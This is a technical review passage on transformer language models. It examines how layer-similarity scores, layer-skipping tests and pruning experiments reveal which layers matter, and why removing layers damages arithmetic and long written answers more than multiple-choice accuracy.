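This result is weaker evidence against similarity in general than it looks. SLEB chose its layers by perplexity on Wikipedia text, and Garcia scored the models by the same measure, which favours SLEB. Using BI scores, Garcia selected very early layers, whereas Men and colleagues selected late ones in every model they tried. The two studies used different models, but differences in the sample texts, or in how each implementation treats unusual tokens and very large entries, could also have changed the ranking. The BI results also varied within Garcia's study. Removing five layers by BI raised Qwen3-8B's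 perplexity by 259.8% in one run and 137.7% in another with nominally the same evaluation, so the two runs probably removed different layers.

The comparison can also give the opposite result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues made two versions of Llama 3 8B, each with five layers removed. They chose the layers by BI for one version and by a single round of perplexity tests for the other, then scored both on text prediction and nine question-answering tests.

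| Llama 3 8B | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8.54 | 73.4 |
| Five layers removed by BI | 28.73 | 65.5 |
| Five layers removed by perplexity | 15.52 | 57.2 |

The perplexity method produced a model that predicted text better but answered fewer questions correctly than the BI version. On MMLU, the BI version scored 57.6 and the perplexity version 26.8, barely above guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues found the same on Llama 3 8B with a quarter of the layers removed. Selection by cosine similarity averaged 60.1 on eight tests, compared with 47.1 for selection by perplexity. On Qwen3-8B, however, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two methods.

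Measuring the damage from removing a layer is a better guide than similarity only if the experimenter measures the right kind of damage. Hinostroza and colleagues' preferred score, the loss of accuracy when a layer is removed, averaged 65.0 when they computed it on a mixture of all eight tests. When they computed it on general web text, the average fell to 50.2, well below cosine similarity, which stayed near 60 whatever text they used. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, a study of vision models, reports that Kim and colleagues found that which layers look redundant in Llama and Qwen models depends substantially on the objective used to score them.

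Using cosine similarity is also faster: removing a quarter of Llama 3 8B took about nine minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours using measured accuracy.

### Where similarity ranks layers badly

CKA has been a poor guide to which layers to remove, though the evidence comes from few models. In Qwen3-8B, the increase was 9.6% when the first layer selected by CKA was removed, against 2.5% for layer 17, which BI and SLEB both selected. With three layers removed, both similarity scores did worse than a random set. The increase was 24.3% for CKA and 20.3% for BI, against 17.2% for the random set and 11.2% for SLEB.

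Across all layers of Qwen3-8B, BI and CKA each had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the damage from removing a single layer. In Pythia-1.4B the correlations were higher, at 0.61 for BI and 0.53 for CKA. Correlations of this size can come largely from the layers at the two ends of the model. In GPT-2 Medium, BI agreed closely with Garcia's swap-based score on how much the boundary layers stand out, but the two scores' rankings of the removable middle layers were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.14).

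Hinostroza and colleagues left the first two and last two layers out of their correlations because those layers are easy to identify as important. This makes their test harder for cosine similarity and more relevant to pruning, where the difficult choice is among middle layers. They report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure overstates the problem, because only the exact position out of 28 counts as correct, and random ranking would fail 96.4% of the time. They also report substantial errors in 53.6% of cases, which is a more useful measure.

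Cosine similarity also gives nearly the same ranking of layers for every dataset, so it cannot detect how the effect of deleting a layer varies between datasets. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowers accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of coding instructions.

### Small changes in early layers

Song and colleagues also attribute the failures of cosine similarity to amplification, which they expect to matter most for early layers because their changes pass through more of the model. If differences grew by 10% at every layer of a 32-layer model, a difference of 0.1 near the bottom would reach 1.44 after 28 more layers, while the same difference near the top would reach only 0.16 after five. Growth at a constant rate is a simplification, since later layers can also shrink an error.

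Garcia's results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation, but they also suggest that the early layers depend on each other. Removing layer 2 alone raised perplexity by 24.1%, slightly more than removing layer 3 alone. The 489.5% increase came only when layers 2, 3 and 5 were all removed. A score based only on one layer's input and output in the intact model could not have predicted this increase, because the damage depends on what the other early layers do.

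Early layers may also receive low BI scores for a reason unrelated to their importance. If one of the first layers writes a few very large entries into the hidden state, every layer after it will seem to leave the state almost unchanged until something removes those entries. The scores then differ very little, and their ranking may depend on details that have little to do with what each layer contributes. Recomputing BI without the largest entries would show whether this happened in Llama 3.1 8B.

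### What a shared representation space would require

If two depths share a representation space, a later layer trained on states from one depth should also work with states from the other. This requires the features it relies on to lie in the same directions at both depths. Their strength relative to the rest of the state must also be similar, because normalisation rescales the state as a whole.

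Cosine similarity tests neither condition. The states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) are almost parallel, but a layer that depends on the second number would treat them differently. The states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 20) have a cosine similarity of only 0.45, but a layer that used only the first two numbers, which are identical, could work with either state if it allowed for the difference in scale. This second example is also a reason for caution about Sun and colleagues' suggestion that low similarity is the more reliable sign and points to separate spaces.

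A hidden state can be useful without resembling the final one. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text, and found that intermediate layers consistently gave better features than the last layer. It also measures the states' information content, geometry and stability under small changes to the input, which describe properties that the angle between two layers' states does not capture.

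A direct test of a shared space has to use states from one depth at another. An experimenter can train a probe on one layer and apply it to a different one, as Balef and colleagues did with tabular models, or skip layers and let the rest of the network process the result. For the middle of Llama 2, the skipping and reordering experiments are therefore much better evidence of a shared space than the cosine matrices. On their own, the matrices support only the narrower claim that the average state changes direction slowly through the middle of the model and quickly at the ends. That is enough to decide which layers to try removing first.

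## Tracing a skipped layer's effect on later layers and later words

The similarity between hidden states measures how much a layer changes the state, but not whether any later layer uses the change. Skipping the layer and measuring how every later layer's update changes can test this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses three tests based on this idea to investigate whether late layers build on earlier layers' results, or whether deep models spread the same kind of small adjustment over more layers.

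### Three tests of influence

The propagated test runs a prompt through the intact model and records every hidden state. It then runs the prompt again without layer $s$, so that $\bar h_{s+1} = \bar h_s$, where the bar marks states in the altered run. All later layers run as usual on the altered states, so the effect can spread from layer to layer. The influence of layer $s$ on a later layer $l$ is the relative change in that layer's update:

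$$D(s,l) = \max_{\text{prompts},\,t}\; \frac{\|g_l(h_l) - g_l(\bar h_l)\|}{\|g_l(h_l)\|}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds what it added before, and a value of 1 means that the change in its update is as long as the original update. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens $t$ and all prompts because a late layer might matter only for the rare problems that need deep computation. A low value therefore means that no token in the tested texts was much affected, but a high value may come from a single token. They similarly measure the effect on predictions as the length of the difference between the two probability vectors, $\|y - \bar y\|$.

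The later-token test skips layer $s$ only for tokens up to a chosen position $t_s$, and measures the effect only on tokens after it:

$$\bar h_{s+1,t} = \bar h_{s,t} \ \text{ for } t \le t_s, \qquad \text{effect measured at } t > t_s$$

Later tokens still pass through layer $s$. Skipping the layer for earlier tokens can affect them only through attention in the layers above $s$, which uses keys and values computed from the earlier tokens' altered states.

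The direct test leaves all the hidden states as they were, subtracts layer $s$'s update from the input of one later layer, and reruns that layer alone:

$$\bar g_l = g_l\big(h_l - g_s(h_s)\big)$$

The layers in between have already run normally, so a change in the result means that layer $l$ itself uses what layer $s$ wrote. Csordás and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the whole state $h_s$, although their text describes subtracting the layer's contribution. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with the version above.

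A simplified model with four layers and no normalisation shows how the results can differ. Each token's state has three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which start at zero. The score of the correct next word is $c$. Layer 1 adds 1 to $a$. Layer 2 adds the token's $a$ to its $b$. Layer 3 adds 0.6 to $c$, plus 0.4 times the previous token's $b$. Layer 4 adds 0.5 to $c$. For the second of two tokens, the intact model's score is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5. The table gives the relative change in each later layer's update at that second token.

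| Intervention | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip layer 1 at both tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Skip layer 1 at the first token only | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Subtract layer 1's update from one later input | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Skip layer 3 at both tokens | – | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| Skip layer 3 at the first token only | – | – | 0 | 1.5 |

Skipping layer 1 changes layer 3's update, but the direct test shows that this effect passes entirely through layer 2. Layer 3 does not affect layer 4 or the later token, yet it supplies two thirds of the score. Removing it lowers the score by 1.0, compared with 0.4 for layer 1.

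### The second half of Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues ran the tests mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten math problems from GSM8K. They chose math because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to changes in the layers. They repeated the tests on the 8B and 405B versions and on three Qwen 3 models.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers' updates, but it changed the predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. In the later-token test, all but a few layers at the very top of the second half had almost no effect on later tokens' updates. Second-half layers also affected the predictions for later tokens much less than first-half layers did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information,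 while the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

Several other measurements change at about the same depth. Near the middle of the model, layer updates become much smaller relative to the hidden state and stay small until the last few layers. Through much of the first half, updates point partly against the current hidden state, which suggests that they erase features. In the second half, they point partly in the same direction as the state, which suggests that they strengthen existing features. Logit lens predictions also begin to approach the model's final predictions around the midpoint.

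These measurements are not fully independent. Small updates have little influence on later layers, as the curse of depth describes, and normalisation largely removes an update parallel to the state. A layer could therefore have little influence because of its update's size and direction, regardless of what it computes.

The large effect on predictions shows that late layers can matter a great deal, but not that they matter as often as early ones, because the statistic is a maximum. Two layers could have the same maximum even if one mattered for nearly every token and the other for only one.

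The direct test found that strongly connected layers are often far apart. When Csordás and colleagues measured only the effects on later tokens, only a few pairs of layers stood out. They suggest that these pairs belong to mechanisms such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Unlike Llama's early layers, its early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. Information from earlier tokens came together only at about layer 40, where a single layer drew on most of the layers before it. Its last layers still had little effect on later predictions.

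### Writing straight to the output

A layer with little influence on later layers can still matter, because its update also goes straight to the output through the residual stream. The last layer is the clearest example. Its influence is zero in all three tests, because no layer comes after it and its output isn't used in processing later tokens. Men and colleagues found that removing it from Llama 2 7B still raised perplexity by about 75%.

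A layer can affect later tokens only through the attention steps above it, so the architecture itself causes some decline in influence towards the top. That can't explain a drop at the midpoint of an 80-layer model, where a layer still has about 40 others above it.

Measuring the current prediction and later tokens separately distinguishes four cases:

| Effect on the current prediction | Effect on later tokens | Likely role |
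|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Computes something that both use |
| Large | Small | Refines the current prediction |
| Small | Large | Stores information for later tokens |
| Small | Small | Contributes little here, or later layers compensate |

The distinction matters most when the model is processing a prompt. When it processes the number 48 in a mathematics problem, its prediction of the next word is not needed, because the prompt already contains that word. The model needs only the information about 48 that will be used at later tokens. If late layers mostly refine the current prediction, the model should be able to skip them for nearly every token of the prompt.

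*POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by skipping the last third of the layers (ten of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) while the model processed the prompt, then running every layer while it wrote the answer. This is the reverse of the OPT-1.3B experiment, in which only the generated tokens skipped layers. He and colleagues filled in the missing keys and values from the output of layer 22. They ran the last prompt token through the full model because it predicts the first word of the answer.

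| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 79.68 | 68.29 | 68.33 |
| Last ten layers skipped for the prompt only | 77.26 | 64.63 | 67.43 |
| A quarter of the layers removed throughout, by ShortGPT | 0.38 | 0.00 | 65.80 |

The comparison with ShortGPT isn't exact, because ShortGPT uses its own criterion to select layers and removes eight rather than ten. Removing the same ten layers at both stages would be a better control. Even without that control, the small loss from skipping them in the prompt is good evidence that prompt tokens hardly need updates from the late layers.

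He and colleagues also estimated each layer's importance separately for prompt processing and generation. They multiplied the layer's update by one number for prompt tokens and another for generated tokens, both set to 1, and measured how strongly the loss responded to small changes in each. The last layers had close to zero importance for the prompt but the highest importance of any layers for generation, as one would expect of layers that write straight to the output.

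In their experiment, every generated token ran through all the layers, so a late layer could still store something at one word of the answer that helps with a later word. The later-token test does cover this case, because Csordás and colleagues placed the cut at different positions in the text.

### Skipping a layer for the whole text or only the prompt

Zhang and colleagues compared skipping one layer throughout with skipping it only while the model processed the prompt. In the second case, the layer runs again once the model starts to answer, so any remaining effect must come from the layer's missing contribution to the stored keys and values, or to the last prompt token's prediction of the first word.

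The experiments used GSM8K problems and five models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In both versions, skipping interior layers disturbed later computation most. The range of influential layers was narrow in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and broader in the 14-billion-parameter one. The direct test gave a similar pattern, so later layers use what the interior layers write.

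This agrees with Csordás and colleagues about the last layers but less well about the first ones, which Zhang and colleagues group with the less influential outer layers. For skipped layers, Zhang and colleagues average each later layer's update over all tokens before comparing updates, so opposite changes can cancel, whereas Csordás and colleagues use the maximum change. If an update grows by 1 at one token and shrinks by 1 at another, the average doesn't change, but the maximum change is above zero.

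If a model without layer 12 writes a different solution during free generation, its later updates will differ partly because the words differ. The direct test avoids this by using the hidden states of the answer that the intact model wrote, so it is the cleaner evidence that later layers depend on the interior ones.

### Effective depth in larger models and reasoning models

If late layers mainly refine predictions, a model's effective depth is the depth at which it switches from building features to refining predictions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) measured this depth in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also tested versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

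They used three definitions. The first is the layer where updates change from pointing against the hidden state to pointing along it. The other two use the logit lens. One is the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap between the early and final top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results on GSM8K as a share of total depth, with the ordinary instruction-tuned model before the slash and the reasoning model after it.

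| Size | Layers | Change of direction | KL divergence halved | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.92 |

By the first definition, larger models do not use a greater share of their layers. The reasoning models use no more depth than the ordinary ones by any definition. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better because they write more intermediate steps, without computing more deeply for each token. The layer-skipping tests were consistent with this, showing weaker influence in the second half of the layers at every model size.

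The numbers are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how many layers are wasted. For the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, refinement takes up the last 27% of the layers by one definition and the last 5% by another. The value of 0.07 is also hard to believe, since the same model scores 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on a harder mathematics test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

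Csordás and colleagues also compared model sizes by training linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, for every pair of layers. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads a similar computation over more layers. They tested only one pair of models, but the result fits the smaller turns per layer found in deeper Pythia models.

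### Whether harder problems use more depth

A model that solved a problem step by step within one pass would need more layers for a problem with more steps. To test this, Csordás and colleagues summarised each set of problems with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens, averaged over the layers above $l$. The evaluation used 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

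They also replaced a single token's hidden state after a given layer with an average state, to find how deep into the network the model still needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens until about the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the calculation in order, it should have needed the numbers for later steps until a deeper layer.

The depth score can miss an increase in the number of layers used, because it measures only their average position. Suppose an easy problem uses layers 20 to 40 and a hard one uses layers 10 to 40, each weighting its layers equally. The hard problem uses 31 layers and the easy one 21, but the hard problem's score is 25 and the easy one's is 30.

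There is some evidence that this happens. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. In one, Michael has a son John, John has a sister Elizabeth, and the model must say what Elizabeth is to Michael. The stories had two to ten links, and every answer was a single token, so the model had to produce it in one pass. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues had averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, and many of those tokens may be easy to predict however hard the problem is.

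In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also answered poorly. Curth and colleagues then changed one family relation in a story and restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. If restoring a token's state brings back the original answer, the relevant information is still at that token. With longer chains, models generally started combining information across tokens at an earlier layer and used more layers to do it.

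The pretrained models made limited use of extra depth, and the restoration tests used at most 30 stories per setting. The results are still enough to reject the strong claim that a model processes every problem with the same depth. They are consistent with the narrower finding that harder problems do not shift computation into the late layers.

### Training that gives late layers more influence

Kapl and colleagues applied the same tests to their 24-layer models, including those grown during training by adding a block of four middle layers at a time. The grown models had higher depth scores than the ordinary model on MATH and MQuAKE. On a task that requires finding the value of a variable, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer.

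The tests also showed that, in each block, skipping the second layer disrupted later tokens most, often through the third layer. The direct test showed that each block's third layer drew on nearly all the layers before it. Averaging over the second half of the model would have hidden these differences between layers.

It is less clear that using more depth improves a model's reasoning. The best grown model scored 18.6 on mathematical word problems, versus 13.8 for the ordinary model. But a model trained with LayerNorm Scaling scored 44.4 on a set of simple synthetic reasoning tasks, versus 34.8 for the ordinary model, even though its depth score was lower. It did worse than the ordinary model on the word problems.

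Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use greater depth for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answer, perhaps because they no longer had to use layers to predict the question's unpredictable wording. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic changed little, whereas Curth and colleagues found clearer adaptation after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on their stories.

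### Protein models

The results so far come from models that predict the next word, and that task might itself push late layers towards refining one prediction. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 protein models from seven families. These models use amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as tokens, and many of the models fill in hidden tokens using the whole sequence at once.

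Such models have no later tokens in the usual sense, so Siji and colleagues adapted the test. They hid 15% of the amino acids, skipped a layer at randomly selected positions, and measured the effect only at hidden positions where the layer still ran. As in the original test, the effect could reach these positions only through attention between tokens.

Late layers again had little influence on other positions in most of the models, so next-word training cannot be the only cause. In the ESM2 family, the contrast between early and late layers grew with model size, and in the 15-billion-parameter version, many layers in the second half could be skipped one at a time with little effect. In ProGen3, which uses only part of its weights for each token, the contrast did not grow with size.

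ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure, had nearly the opposite pattern. Skipping layers in its first half usually had little effect on other positions, and the most influential layers were around the middle or later. Over the first 60% of the layers, its ability to predict the effects of mutations barely improved, and its hidden states for a protein's sequence closely resembled those for the same protein's structure. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form before the main computation begins. Skipping the second half of ESM3 because that half had little influence in Llama would remove the layers that contribute most to ESM3's performance.

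## Which abilities fail when layers are removed

A model with several layers removed can often still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer write the answer itself. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed either eight attention steps or eight MLP steps from Mistral 7B without retraining, and tested each version on both kinds of task.

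| Mistral 7B Instruct | Full model | Eight attention steps removed | Eight MLP steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| MMLU alone | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Written answers, average of five tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K alone | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open alone (short factual answers) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Guessing would average about 40 on the five multiple-choice tests, because three of them have two options and two have four. The fall from 69.3 to 64.3 therefore removes about a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing, while its score on written answers falls by 96%. Guessing accounts for only a small part of this contrast. The contrast also fits the finding by Gromov and colleagues that MMLU scores can hold up without a large block of deep layers.

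Removing parts of a model can make its written answers break down into repetition, as well as adding mistakes. He et al. gave Qwen2.5 7B the GSM8K problem about the girl selling clips. With four attention steps or four MLP steps removed, the model still gave the correct answer, 72. With eight MLP steps removed, it began with a sensible phrase about calculating the total, then repeated "and your" endlessly.

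### The softmax account

He and colleagues explain the split by following the damage through three stages: the hidden state $h$, the scores $z = Wh$ that the model gives to each token (the logits), and the probabilities that softmax makes from them. If $\Delta h_\perp$ is the part of the change in the state that is perpendicular to the state itself, then for small changes

$$1 - \cos(h, h + \Delta h) \approx \frac{\|\Delta h_\perp\|^2}{2\|h\|^2}$$

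A missing step usually changes the state by little relative to its length, so the similarity stays high. The logits behave in much the same way. For the probabilities, however, He and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits, $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is its variance weighted by token probability, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, normally 1. The size of the logits does not appear in the formula, so a change that is tiny compared with the logits can still alter the prediction.

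A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the effect.

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | 20 | 19 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong word | 19 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Third word | 18 | 18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Fourth word | 18 | 18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The cosine similarity is 0.999 between the two sets of logits but only 0.66 between the two sets of probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.39, and the approximation gives 0.34.

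A multiple-choice test compares only the tokens for the answer options. If the right option has a logit of 12 and the next best has 9, a change of 1 in each cannot reverse their order, whatever happens to the other tokens. He et al. found that the option letters usually had low probabilities, which changed less than those of the top tokens, so the best option often stayed the best.

The second half of this account, about the small set of options, is convincing, but the first half blames softmax too much. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so it has no effect on the text if a model always writes its top-ranked token. In the example, the wrong word already ranked above the right one in the logits.

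The high similarity of the logits may also be misleading. Adding the same number to every logit pushes the cosine similarity towards 1 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, subtracting the average from each set of logits lowers their similarity from 0.999 to 0.64, about the same as for the probabilities. The shared offset hid a change that was already large, and converting the logits to probabilities did not amplify it. Subtracting the average from a real model's logits would show how much of the reported gap in similarity between logits and probabilities comes from a shared offset.

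The measurements also do not show how the errors from eight missing steps combine or what later layers do to them. At every token, He and colleagues ran the full model, left out one attention or MLP step, and compared the hidden states just after that step. This comparison is Block Influence (BI) applied to half a layer. They then applied $W$ to those intermediate states, as the logit lens does.

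### Errors that build up over a long answer

He and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5 7B, with eight attention steps missing throughout. Its outputs were most similar to the full model's at the first generated token and much less similar afterwards. By then the two models had different inputs, since each continues from its own output.

This feedback could ruin long answers even if the damage at each token were slight. Suppose a solution contains 100 tokens that all have to be right. If the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it finishes correctly 37% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it finishes correctly 0.6% of the time. On this view, a model might score zero on GSM8K without having lost any particular ability.

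Low similarity at later tokens is weak evidence for this, though, because two models that word the same correct solution differently will also diverge. He and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared pruning with quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. The quantised model's divergence jumped at one point mainly because the model had already answered the question and was writing redundant text.

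Better evidence comes from reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two such models and varied the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. With two or three layers removed, Qwen3-8B no longer gained much from extra tokens, although its MMLU score fell only gradually as layers were removed. Removing just one layer substantially reduced the gain for s1.1-7B, a model trained on long solutions. In one failed solution, s1.1-7B found the correct prime number, 17, and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility.

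The study is less clear about removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B. Its introduction describes a collapse on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, but according to its detailed results, the model still largely benefits from longer reasoning. Each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score, so AIME24 is a poor test for small differences. The damage from removing two or more layers is clearer, and sampling up to 32 answers per problem did not make up for it.

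Repetition and drift can hide abilities that a model still has. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for pruning that sets individual weights to zero instead of removing layers. On maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve, increasing the share of weights removed from 50% to 60% raised the share of answers that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%. The share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. Across the whole test, about two fifths of the unfinished solutions at 60% already contained the right answer.

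They then gave the pruned model the intact model's solutions instead of having it generate its own. At the point where the intact model had stopped reasoning, the 60% version still gave the stop marker an average probability of 0.92. It could identify the stopping point but often failed to reach it in its own text. These numbers don't measure the effect of removing layers, but an experimenter could use the same method to test that. They could give a layer-dropped model the intact model's solution up to each calculation and check whether it still gets the next number right.

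### Arithmetic in a single step

A test that needs only one token comes close to this, because errors can't build up from one token to the next. Shrestha and colleagues used one in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, after removing single layers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first had the models write maths solutions, code and news summaries. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on maths and code but hardly affected the summaries, which suffered only when the text itself broke down. A summary can lose a detail and still be mostly right, whereas one wrong digit or bracket can ruin a solution or a program.

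The one-token test gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and compared the probabilities they assigned to the digits 0 to 9 as the next token. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both the probability of the right digit and the share of problems on which it ranked first. These were roughly the same layers whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

Accumulated error alone cannot explain this result, because the model had to choose only once. The model also had only ten digits to choose from, so the result counts against the simplest reading of the softmax account, in which having few possible answers should protect a damaged model.

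But the test does not show that the missing layers do the calculating. The models may have lost the ability to read the numbers or to bring them together at the last token. A control with the same format and no arithmetic, such as asking for the second number in the list, would help separate these possibilities. The problems are also hard to solve in one pass, and even the unpruned base version of Llama 3.1 8B got only 58% right. In a GSM8K solution, by contrast, the model can write down an intermediate result, such as 12, before subtracting 6.

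The most likely explanation for the GSM8K collapse combines both kinds of damage. If a model gets each calculation right 99% of the time, it will solve 95% of problems that need five calculations. If removing the layer lowers that accuracy to 80%, the model will solve only 33% of them, even though it still gets most individual calculations right.

The published examples of failed solutions are consistent with this. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) includes solutions by models with one layer missing, and Sun and colleagues include one by Llama 2 7B with some of its middle layers running in parallel. In each, the model chose suitable calculations but got the numbers wrong.

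| Model and change | What the model wrote | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B without layer 23 | 120 / 0.4 = 2,400 | 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without layer 15 | 480 / 60 = 96 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B, middle layers in parallel | 16.50 × 3 = 50.50 | 49.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, middle layers in parallel | 42 × 3 = 142 | 126 |

These hand-picked examples show that a model can remain fluent and follow the plan of a solution while getting the arithmetic wrong, but they can't show how often this happens. Sun and colleagues also found that scores on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions, declined most steeply under most of their changes, including skipping and reversing layers. They suggest that reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks such as HellaSwag do. ARC is multiple choice, so having to write out an answer can't be the only reason for the decline. Their rescaling of the scores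 makes the steepness harder to interpret, because a small loss looks like a steep fall if the intact model is only a little better than guessing.

### Repetition and brackets

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to looping text. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether loops could explain their own results by counting repeated four-token sequences after each deletion. The counts and scores sometimes changed together, as when they removed layer 2 of Qwen. But near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text was largely normal. Removing layer 24 of Mistral caused a burst of repetition without hurting the task score, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself.

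Repetition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for failure, at least in solutions of ordinary length. It may still be the main problem in solutions thousands of tokens long, where a model has many more chances to fall into a loop.

Failures are easier to diagnose in code, since running a program often reveals the type of error. After Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 of Qwen, mismatched brackets became much more common. In one of their examples, a model wrote a reasonable loop for checking whether a list reads the same in both directions, but closed a square bracket with a round one. After certain deletions, Mistral made more errors in the markers that separate code from ordinary text. Such errors can make a program fail even if its logic is sound.

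### Training the ability back

If the removed layers held something the rest of the model cannot supply, training should not easily restore it. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen and eight each from Llama and Mistral, then trained all the remaining weights on the intact models' solutions to the GSM8K training problems. This is close to the most favourable training possible for that test.

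| GSM8K accuracy (%) | After removal | After training | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 51.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1 | 65.2 | 89.4 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 11.3 | 46.1 |

Training on about 54,000 example solutions recovered nearly two thirds of Llama's original score, so the 0.9% does not mean that the ability was lost beyond quick repair. The remaining layers either still had most of what they needed or learned it quickly, but a healed model's score is not enough to tell which.

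The remaining gap is real but not a hard limit. Mistral reached only 11.3% here, compared with 28.5% for the version trained with reinforcement learning after losing seven layers. The two versions differed in which layers were removed and how they were trained, so the 11.3% must partly reflect those choices. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

Much more training does not guarantee that arithmetic recovers either. Minitron is a publicly released version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and still did badly on the one-token arithmetic problems. A model with half the layers may have too little depth to do such a calculation in one pass, however long it is trained. If so, removing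 a different set of layers of the same size would not help.

### Retrieval, knowledge and reasoning at different depths

If different abilities rely on different layers, the layers whose removal hurts performance should differ between tasks. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and measured performance on several tasks, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They conclude that retrieval and knowledge depend on shallow layers, while reasoning depends on middle and deep ones.

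| Task | Model | How they scored it | Where removal hurt most | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value by its key | Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of the answer | First few layers | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of the options | Early layers | 0.3 |
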